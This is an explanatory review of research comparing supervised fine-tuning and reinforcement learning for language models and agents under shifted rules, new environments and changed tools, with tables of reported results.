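The abstention experiments changed how models respond to unfamiliar questions by changing the labels or the rewards. The choice between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) may also matter. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. SFT lowered accuracy under the new rules and RL raised it. The paper's title became a slogan, but several later studies dispute either its claim about SFT or its claim about RL. Most of the experiments use open models with 3 to 11 billion parameters, and all the RL in them uses automatic rewards, not human feedback.

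### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. Under the rule in the training prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. Under the rule in the test prompt, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every test hand contained at least one of them. For two kings, a three and an ace, the answer under the training rule is 10 + 10 + 3 + 1. Under the test rule, it is 13 + 13 − 3 + 1.

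In the navigation task, the model follows directions along a city route and chooses one action at each point. The training prompts list absolute directions, such as "north" and "southwest", as the possible turns, while the test prompts use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and an image version. Since the prompt always states the current rule, the change between training and test prompts is a covariate shift.

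Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on each task with SFT. From that checkpoint they continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for both. In the RL runs, a program checked each answer and returned whether it was right, and the model could then try again. The table gives accuracy under the new rules, measured as the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of individual steps that were correct in navigation.

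| Test under the new rule (%) | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The checkpoint chose the right action 80.8% of the time with relative directions before further SFT, so that training did damage in the sense defined earlier rather than just widening a gap. RL's gains in the card game were small, and the model still failed on 85% of the text hands after RL. The gains also depended on the chance to revise. With the same computation, RL improved accuracy under the new card rule by 0.5 points when the model had one round of checking and by 6.0 points when it had ten.

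The pattern was similar when only the images changed. After training on black suits, RL raised accuracy on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised success on routes in nine cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so the percentages correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes.

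However, every RL run failed without a first round of SFT, because the base model wrote long, unstructured replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer. Too much SFT was also a problem. When RL started from a checkpoint that got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new directions, the model didn't recover. The experiments therefore compare a lot of SFT with a little SFT followed by RL.

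The score of 1.3% is oddly low, since random guessing among the six actions permitted with relative directions (four turns, "forward" and "stop") would be right about 17% of the time. The sample routes in the paper all begin with a turn, and an episode ends after two failed tries at a step. An agent that kept answering "east" where the prompt now required "left" would fail at the first turn and never reach the steps where "forward" is correct. This habit alone could produce a score near zero, even if the agent still knew how to navigate.

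### Training on the model's own outputs

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes a reason why RL does less harm than SFT. RL trains on the model's own answers, so it raises the probability of things the model already does some of the time. SFT trains on answers from another source, to which the model may have assigned very low probability, and fitting them can take a much larger change to the model.

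The argument is easiest to follow when every answer is either right or wrong. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability for answer $y$, and let $Z$ be the total probability it gives to correct answers. Sampling from the model and keeping only the correct answers produces the distribution $q(y)=\pi_0(y)/Z$. For any distribution $p$ that is always correct,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{1}{Z}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

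The last term is zero only if $p=q$, so $q$ is the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent, even without a KL penalty.

Their simplest experiment shows how a task can have many correct policies. A small network is given a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, "8" is also correct. Suppose the network starts with probabilities of 60% for "4", 20% for "8" and 20% for "7". Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling their probabilities gives 75% for "4" and 25% for "8", a divergence of log(1/0.8) = 0.22 from the starting probabilities. SFT that always labels this image "8" would also make the network always correct on it, but with a divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.61.

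The researchers had first trained this network to recognise pictures of clothing as well as digits. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. When they plotted the lost accuracy against the network's divergence from its starting point on the digits, both methods followed the same curve, which explained 96% of the variation. This divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, predicted forgetting best. The theorem uses the reverse divergence, which explained 93%.

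Two further runs suggest that the training data matter more than the algorithm. SFT forgot less than RL when it was trained on the correct labels closest to the starting network's own answers, and it did about as well as RL when it was trained on the outputs of an RL-trained network.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. Divergence explained 71% of the variation here, less than in the digit experiment.

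RL also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of the answers' source, the researchers tested two other methods on the chemistry questions. One sampled answers from the model and trained only on the correct ones, and it behaved like GRPO. The other learned from wrong answers written by a different model, and it behaved like SFT. In this test, therefore, the source of the answers made the difference.

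These experiments measure how much a model forgets, whereas Chu and colleagues tested new rules. Their navigation task also involved forgetting, because the checkpoint could already follow relative directions and further SFT destroyed that ability. A smaller change to the model might have preserved it, but staying close to the checkpoint cannot by itself explain why RL added another 11 points.

### Errors that build up over many steps

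An older argument against training agents by imitation is that demonstrations contain only the states the demonstrator reached. If the agent clicks the wrong link, it may land on a page that appears in no demonstration, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and the agent has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making an error at each step as long as it stays in the demonstrator's states. In the worst case, every step after the first error is also wrong. The first error falls on step $t$ with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and it then spoils at most $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

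$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le \varepsilon T^2.$$

The classical bound on an agent's errors is usually written as $\varepsilon T^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step and $T$ is the number of steps. An agent that always recovered from its errors would make only $\varepsilon T$ errors on average. With an error rate of 1%, the worst case is 2.1 wrong steps in a 20-step task, compared with 0.2 for the agent that recovers. In a 40-step task, it is 8.2 compared with 0.4. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the worst case.

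In the simpler case, errors are independent, so a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step then has a probability of $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$ of completing 20 steps without an error. When errors compound, this probability is the same, because the agent stays in familiar states until its first error. The difference is in the other 64% of attempts, where an agent that can't recover may fail completely after one small mistake.

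If errors were independent, Chu and colleagues' per-step scores would imply much lower success rates over whole routes. An agent with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete 43% of ten-step routes without an error, and one with 80.8% would complete 12%. In the version with images, RL reached 45.0% per step, which would give 0.03%. Chu and colleagues report that neither method completed more than 1% of the routes in that version under the new directions.

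RL trains the agent in the states it reaches itself, including those after its own mistakes. This advantage doesn't require a reward. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a 2011 result that learning on the agent's own states can beat learning from recorded demonstrations, even when the same expert supervises both.

However, compounding errors explain little of the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. The navigation program moves the agent to the next point only after a correct action, so a wrong turn never takes it down an unknown street. In the card game, Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on attempts that included errors and the program's messages about them. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, so a lack of mistakes in the training data doesn't explain SFT's failure there. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than its data, but the face cards counted as 10 in all of these examples.

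### Still playing by the old rule

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) varied what Chu and colleagues had kept fixed. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training prompts called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". After SFT, both models had success rates above 90% with these names, but the rates fell to zero when test prompts renamed the moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

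To find out why, the researchers gave the models prompts with the new rule but scored their answers by the old one. A model that had lost the ability to play would fail this test too. Qwen solved 93% of the Sokoban puzzles and Llama 90%, almost as many as with the original prompts. In the card game, Llama scored 68%, compared with 71% in the ordinary test. But Qwen had not simply kept to the old rule in the card game. When face cards counted as 5, it scored 1% by the old rule and 23% by the new one.

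In the other three cases, the models could still play but ignored the sentence that stated the rule. That sentence had been the same in every training example, so a model could reach a low loss without using it. This failure resembles that of the agent that ran to the end of the level after the coin had moved, and it fits the guess that the navigation model kept answering with compass directions.

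The remedy was to vary the rule across training examples and state it in each prompt. In Sokoban, four random words replaced the names of the four moves. In the card game, the face cards might all count as 8, or the jack, queen and king as 7, 8 and 9. After SFT on such examples, both models solved between 84% and 92% of the Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves. Their success rate under the old rule fell to zero, as expected of models that follow the prompt.

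This result removes the premise that SFT cannot teach a model to follow a changed instruction. But varied rules alone did not solve the original card problem, as Llama's scores show:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success rate (%) | Training rule: all 10 | All 5 | 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 |
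| SFT on worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after a little SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 |

The test with 11, 12 and 13 changes the rule and also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never occurred in training. An answer-only demonstration shows the final equation but not how to find it. There are only 1,820 possible hands if suits and order don't matter, so the 10,000 demonstrations probably covered most of them. A model could do fairly well under the training rule by recalling equations, but those equations wouldn't work when a king is worth 13. Demonstrations that included the reasoning raised success on this test to 86%, even when the rule didn't vary in training.

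Training on worked reasoning was not always a substitute for training on varied rules. In Sokoban, models trained on worked reasoning with fixed names for the moves solved only 21% to 22% of puzzles when random symbols replaced those names. Models trained on worked reasoning with varied names solved 99% to 100%.

The worked reasoning behind the best SFT results came from Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained by RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept the correct ones. The experiment shows that a model can learn to handle the new rule by imitating good reasoning, but RL helped produce that reasoning.

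The comparison with RL has other limits. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions. A developer who doesn't know the future rules couldn't select that checkpoint. RL was also a weak baseline for Llama in Sokoban, where it reached only 43% under the training rule. But on five-card hands, Llama scored 37% with RL and 23% with the best SFT recipe.

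Lin and colleagues also tested the explanation based on distance from the starting model. They added a penalty to SFT for changing the model's parameters or its output probabilities. The penalty helped with changed instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and it sometimes lowered accuracy on the training task and on harder puzzles. Distance therefore seems to account for part of the damage in these two games, but less than the unchanging prompt does.

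### The number of attempts each method learns from

Another objection is that RL uses more data. In a typical comparison on mathematics problems, SFT and RL use the same questions, but SFT trains on one correct answer to each while RL trains on several attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this explains RL's advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured its average score on 12 reasoning benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams. RL, with eight attempts per question, raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8.

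With one correct answer per question, SFT did as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the other benchmarks. It mattered who had written the answers. Answers from the RL-trained version of the same model worked better on average than answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. The results varied greatly by benchmark, as these four show:

| Benchmark | Starting model | RL | SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers |
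|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 45.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 10.9 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 40.1 | 43.6 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 9.2 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 1.1 |

A score of 1.1 on MMLU-Pro is far below random guessing, since the questions have at most ten options. The model probably often failed to give its answer in the format the scoring program required. Some of the average difference between SFT and RL may therefore come from answer format rather than reasoning.

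The researchers then enlarged the SFT sets in stages:

| What SFT matched in the RL run | Training examples | Result on the non-mathematical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better than one answer to every question |
| Correct attempts | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| All attempts, right and wrong | About 138,000 | About equal to RL |

The largest set included about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, which SFT imitated like the correct ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that these attempts helped because many of their intermediate steps were correct. In the best set of this size, 90% of the examples came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. SFT on this set did better than RL on the non-mathematical benchmarks.

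This means we can't assume that earlier comparisons gave the two methods equal data. The objection applies less directly to Chu and colleagues, who matched the amount of computation and found that their SFT model got worse the longer it trained. More examples with the same fixed rule would probably not have helped that model.

One possible reason that more attempts at the same questions help with other subjects is that they include more of the rare solution methods. Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods in the training data, and it found 138, many of them rare. Larger training sets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used them more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them. This is only a correlation, because a larger set also contains more examples of everything else.

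A simplified mathematical model supports the explanation. Each question in the model has $K$ correct methods, and the test requires a particular one. As $K$ grows large, SFT almost always succeeds on methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of its examples, but at most half the time on those below $1/K$. RL succeeds on all $K$ methods because its reward is the same for each. The result depends on the assumption that pretraining has already linked each clue in a question to its method, so that training only has to direct attention to the clues.

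As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the most successful SFT needed an RL-trained model to write most of its examples. Together with Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, this suggests that much of RL's advantage comes from the data it generates, which another model can learn from by imitation. A developer would still have to pay for the RL run or find a comparable source of examples. Closeness to the starting model is not all that matters, because adding some answers from a different model improved the results.

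### Reinforcement learning that did not transfer

The claim that reinforcement learning generalises does not always hold either. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In a typical question, Anna puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Ben moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Anna will look. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for the required format.

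The researchers trained seven versions of the model, one for each combination of three data sets. Each version became much more accurate on the data sets it had trained on. On FANToM, which asks about conversations that people join and leave, accuracy rose from 27.0% to between 91% and 93% for the versions trained on it. On OpenToM, a benchmark that no version had trained on, the seven versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the original model scored 59.2%. With about 600 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

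The version trained only on ExploreToM, a set of adversarial stories, scored 14.5% on FANToM. The untrained model scored 27.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 20.5% when it didn't, so the drop is 12.5 or 6 points depending on the baseline. The higher baseline is probably fairer, because the trained versions also reasoned before they answered.

The gain disappeared even when the conversations stayed the same and only the type of question changed. FANToM also has questions that require a list of the characters who know a certain fact. The model trained on FANToM's true-or-false questions scored 40.9% on these list questions, compared with 43.0% without that training.

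HiToM, the remaining data set, gives some evidence of what the model learned. A first-order question in HiToM asks what Anna believes, a second-order question asks what Ben thinks Anna believes, and so on up to the fourth order.

| Orders in the training data (accuracy, %) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
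| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

After training on the first three orders, the model did best on the fourth, which it had never seen and which should be the hardest. But training on fourth-order questions alone nearly halved accuracy on the simplest ones. This suggests that the model had not learned a general ability to trace beliefs, since a model that can trace four levels should also manage one. Sarangi and Salam infer that it exploited regularities in the stories, which a program had generated from templates, but they did not identify those regularities.

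These results show that rewarding correct answers is not always enough to teach a general skill. RL reinforces any method that produces the right answer, including one that works only because of how the training stories were written. Hou and colleagues' RL run did transfer to other subjects, but it used many thousands of mathematics problems, while Sarangi and Salam took 900 examples from each data set. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether variety in the training data explains the difference in transfer. Sarangi and Salam also ran no comparison with SFT, which might have transferred just as badly.

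### Imitation under mild shifts

Chu and colleagues found that SFT did worse under every shift they tried. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) report that a model trained by imitation handled smaller shifts. In their main task, an agent manages a store of energy. At each step it either charges or works, and working earns a higher reward when the store is fuller. Each action changes the energy level with a probability $p$ that differs from task to task. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained language model on optimal play in up to 3,200 such tasks, and its prompt for each new task included two demonstrations.

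They measured the optimality gap, the share of the best achievable reward that the agent misses:

| Steps in the task | Random actions | Demonstrations in the prompt only | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

In training, $p$ was at least 0.5. When the researchers tested the model with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.5, the gaps stayed low at all three lengths. In another version, the agent saw its energy level correctly only 80% of the time during training. Its gap was nearly the same when this figure was 60%, 70% or 90%.

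This shows that SFT doesn't always fail when the test differs from training. But the shift was much milder than a new card rule, because the actions kept their names and effects and only their chance of success changed. The training tasks also varied in $p$, so the model had to read the demonstrations to learn about the current task, much as Lin and colleagues' varied prompts made their models read the rule. The study compares the fine-tuned model with the untuned one, random play and another imitation-trained network, so it can't show whether RL would have done better.

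Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound for a simplified version of their model. If the model's errors in estimating the value of each action have a fixed average size, the reward it loses grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. They assume that these errors stay limited in the states the agent itself reaches. The classical bound for imitation doesn't make this assumption, so it allows the loss to grow with the square of the number of steps.

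The gap on five-step tasks also rose from about 3% to about 20% when the demonstrations in the prompt showed random play instead of optimal play. An agent on a new website usually has no demonstrations of how to use it.

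## Agents in new environments and with changed tools

The card-game and Sokoban experiments changed only a rule or the names of the moves. In practice, an agent may have to work in an environment with different goals, commands and feedback, or with tools that have changed since its training. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test agents under these conditions, using open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their results suggest that RL in one environment helps far more in that environment than in others, but the results conflict on whether it also lowers scores in other environments.

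### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in five text environments, one at a time. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions with a search tool. In ALFWorld, it does tasks in a simulated household, such as opening cupboards and heating food. In TextCraft, it crafts Minecraft items from recipes, and in BabyAI, it finds objects on a grid.

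The researchers split the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones, based on how well the 7B model did on them before training. They then trained the model on one group and tested it on both. The table gives the 7B model's scores on the hard tasks.

| Hard tasks in | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
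| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points, which is 94% of the gain from training on the hard tasks. In SearchQA, training on easy questions achieved 64% of the corresponding gain. A likely reason is that easy and hard shopping tasks use the same pages and commands, so practice on either kind teaches the agent to operate the shop. Hard SearchQA questions may need a better search strategy, which easy questions don't teach.

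The agents also became more efficient. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model averaged 4.2 turns per task, down from 10.8. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order produced the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so the evidence for it is mixed.

### From one environment to another

Xi and colleagues then tested each agent in the four environments where it had not trained. These are the 7B model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each task:

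| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Mean change in other environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
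| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training raised the score in the same environment by 15 to 65 points. In the other environments, the average gain was 3.4 points for the 7B model and 3.3 for the 3B model. (One overall average in the paper, for the 3B model trained on SearchQA, doesn't match the individual scores. They give a gain of 7.4 points, not 4.6.)

Even the average gain of 3.4 points depends heavily on one test environment, BabyAI, where scores rose by 10.6 points on average after training in other environments. Without BabyAI, the average gain falls to 1.7 points. Across both models, scores in new environments rose in 28 of 40 cases and fell in 12.

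Some skills did carry over to new environments. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. In an example from the paper, the original model pasted the entire shopping request into the search box and got irrelevant products, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item. Agents didn't learn this skill in every environment. In a SearchQA test, an agent trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search until it failed.

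The largest loss was in WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. However, the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so the missing list alone cannot explain the 7B model's drop.

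Training in other environments helped agents least on ALFWorld and SearchQA. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the two environments' strict command rules and uninformative feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action, so a new agent can't tell whether it chose the wrong object or used the wrong wording.

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini classify the agents' failures. In WebShop, agents trained there contradicted themselves or forgot earlier results in 4.3% of their failures, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. An agent that is able to search can therefore still lose track of what it has found on long, unfamiliar pages.

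### Training in several environments

If training in one environment helps little in others, developers can train the agent in more of them. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model fully in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round lowered the score in the first environment by only 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

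The first round didn't make the second more effective, however. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent scored lower in the second environment than an agent trained only there. The average difference was 2.3 points. Xi and colleagues say that sequential training matches or exceeds single-environment training overall, but these scores support the weaker claim that one agent can learn two environments with slightly lower scores in each.

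The effect of BabyAI training on an agent's WebShop score depended on its earlier training. An agent trained in WebShop and then in BabyAI kept its WebShop score of 86.4. An agent trained in TextCraft and then in BabyAI, but never in WebShop, fell from 38.3 to 23.0 in WebShop. Skill learned directly in WebShop seems to have survived BabyAI training better than skill transferred from TextCraft.

The order of training also affected the agent's scores in environments where it had never trained. It scored 40.6 in TextCraft after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first step before the stricter SearchQA.

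Training the agent in all five environments one after another led to final scores similar to those from training it on a random mixture of tasks, though the agent forgot some of ALFWorld and SearchQA in the long sequences. Because these runs used every environment, they show that an agent can learn several known environments, but not whether training on the mixture prepares it for a new one.

### Falling scores outside the training environment

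In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and found that scores in other environments usually fell. They started from two models, prepared as described earlier, one with 20 steps of RL in WebShop and the other with SFT on data from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

The table shows results for the model that started with SFT. Each score is a success rate averaged over the last four checkpoints of each of three runs.

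| RL training in | WebShop | ALFWorld | Sokoban | SciWorld | Mean change in other environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 21.9 | 14.1 | 18.0 | – |
| WebShop | 67.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 30.5 | 82.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| Sokoban | 34.0 | 20.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 35.8 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 | −2.2 |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. The other starting model lost more, an average of 9.5 points over six tests. Its WebShop success rate fell from 34.4% to 15.2% after training in ALFWorld and to 15.0% after training in Sokoban. These losses fit the earlier definition of damage.

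Two of the environments appear in both studies, which allows a more direct comparison:

| Starting model | Train in ALFWorld, test in WebShop | Train in WebShop, test in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B (Xi) | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Xi) | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Llama after 20 RL steps in WebShop (Liu) | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Llama after SFT (Liu) | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

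The choice of environments therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The models also came from different families and were prepared differently. Xi and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-tuned models, while Liu and colleagues started from models that had just learned some of the skills in the tests, so there was more recent learning to lose.

Xi and colleagues' sequential runs complicate this explanation, because the skills their agents learned were also recent but survived well. Those agents had trained until their scores stopped improving, whereas one of the Llama models had trained in WebShop for only 20 steps. Perhaps a half-learned skill is easier to disrupt. Researchers could test this by training both Qwen and Llama in WebShop for 20 steps, continuing in ALFWorld and comparing how much WebShop skill each model loses.

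The teams also scored WebShop differently, with Liu and colleagues counting only complete successes and Xi and colleagues using a graded reward. If a graded score gives credit for the right shoe in the wrong size, it will fall less than a success rate when an agent gets more details wrong. The graded reward could therefore hide some damage in WebShop, but not in ALFWorld, where both teams used all-or-nothing rewards.

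### Longer observations and harder planning

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environments that might explain why some did more harm than others. One was the amount of information in each observation, which they measured by its length. ALFWorld, the most harmful environment, had the shortest observations, averaging 1,572 characters. The other three averaged between 2,851 and 3,114.

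The other property was planning complexity, measured by steps per attempt. WebShop did the second most harm and had the shortest attempts, averaging 33.9 steps compared with 42.0 to 44.0 in the other environments. Failed attempts counted as 50 steps, so this measure also reflects how often the agent failed.

Realism seemed to matter less. An agent trained on Sokoban's abstract grid had a 13.0% success rate in SciWorld, compared with 10.0% for one trained in ALFWorld, even though SciWorld and ALFWorld require similar kinds of action.

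Liu and colleagues trained the agent longer in SciWorld to check whether training there had done the least harm because the agent had also learned the least. The longer training doubled the gain in SciWorld to about 41 points and raised the average loss elsewhere from 2.2 to 4.0 points. Doubling the training in Sokoban raised the average loss elsewhere from 3.7 to 4.7 points. Both losses were still smaller than the 6.7 points lost after training in ALFWorld.

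Four environments are too few to establish which properties matter, and Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative. The ranking may also depend on the model. In Xi and colleagues' results, training on TextCraft led to the best scores in other environments with the 7B model but the worst with the 3B model.

Liu and colleagues then changed one of the properties directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read that a wall is blue or that a monitor shows a shopping page. The goal, the available actions and the reward stayed the same. Each training attempt had a 50% chance of including these distractors.

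Training with distractors produced a higher success rate than ordinary RL in 11 of 15 tests in other environments, a lower rate in three and the same rate in one. The average improvement was 2.8 points. After WebShop training, for example, the SFT-prepared model's success rate in ALFWorld was 25.8% with distractors and 17.0% without. Success in the training environment changed by 4 points or less. Even with distractors, only one of the 15 scores ended above the starting model's, so distractors reduced the loss from training more often than they produced a gain.

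Liu and colleagues treat the distractor result as causal evidence that richer observations help. But the distractors also made the observations more varied, and that variety may be the cause, since varied prompts helped SFT models follow new rules in Sokoban. A control run could add the same irrelevant sentences to every observation. If varied distractors worked better than fixed ones of the same length, the amount of text could not be the whole explanation.

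### Earlier fine-tuning and written reasoning

The Llama starting model that had gone through SFT also lost less of its WebShop skill after RL in Sokoban. Its success rate fell by 4.3 points, compared with 19.4 points for the Llama model without SFT. The SFT data for WebShop and ALFWorld consisted of the model's own attempts, not filtered for success, so exposure to an environment may protect a skill even if many of the examples are failures.

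The pattern reversed in Sokoban, which SFT didn't include. After RL in WebShop, the Sokoban success rate barely changed for the model without SFT, going from 12.5% to 12.8%, but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for the SFT-prepared model. Liu and colleagues conclude that a preparatory round of SFT makes the skills it covers more stable and other skills more fragile. The evidence that other skills become more fragile comes from one environment not covered by SFT, where scores were low throughout.

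Written reasoning made a larger difference in some tests. Liu and colleagues repeated the RL runs with agents that output actions without first writing out their reasoning. One such agent, trained in ALFWorld, did slightly better there than the agent that reasoned, with success rates of 77.0% and 73.0%. But the SFT-prepared model trained in ALFWorld without reasoning succeeded in only 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% for the agent that reasoned.

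Agents trained without reasoning did better in three of five tests on Sokoban, so the advantage of reasoning wasn't universal. Those agents also took the tests without reasoning, so the comparison combines two effects. Reasoning during training may prevent an agent from learning narrow habits, and reasoning during the test may help it work out what to do. Testing every agent both with and without reasoning would separate the effects.

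### Errors that cascade through tool calls

A change can also affect only one part of an environment, for example when a company renames or replaces a tool. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in a setting they call OpenAgent. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool returns a place's name from its phone number, and another returns coordinates from a name. To locate a place from its phone number, the agent must call the first tool and pass the result to the second. The researchers replaced the real names and numbers with random ones so the agent couldn't answer from memory.

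Suppose the first tool returns nothing and the agent invents a place name. In its next call, the agent uses the right format but looks up the wrong place. The invented name also remains in the agent's input, where it can affect every later call. Misunderstanding the question at the start can also cause later errors, because the agent may choose the wrong sequence of tools.

Lv and colleagues' tasks took one to six steps, enough for small error rates to add up. An agent that misreads one result in ten and never recovers would complete 53% of six-call tasks, and repairing half of its misreadings would raise this to 74%.

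They trained one agent with SFT and another with GRPO on the same kinds of task, then changed the queries, tools, returned results or whole domain. Both agents coped well with superficial changes, such as a new keyword for a tool's inputs or results in a Markdown table instead of the usual format. Other changes caused more trouble:

| Change | SFT agent | RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool's description now forbids its use | Often calls the tool anyway | Follows the description more often |
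| Random tool names, such as "Tool_2A3D" | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls less |
| A price calculation uses a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | Tends to use the old factor | Adapts better to the new factor |
| A tool tells the agent to use a replacement | Often invents a result and continues | Switches to the replacement |
| A tool returns nothing, with no warning | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
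| Two tools must now be called in the opposite order | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls sharply |

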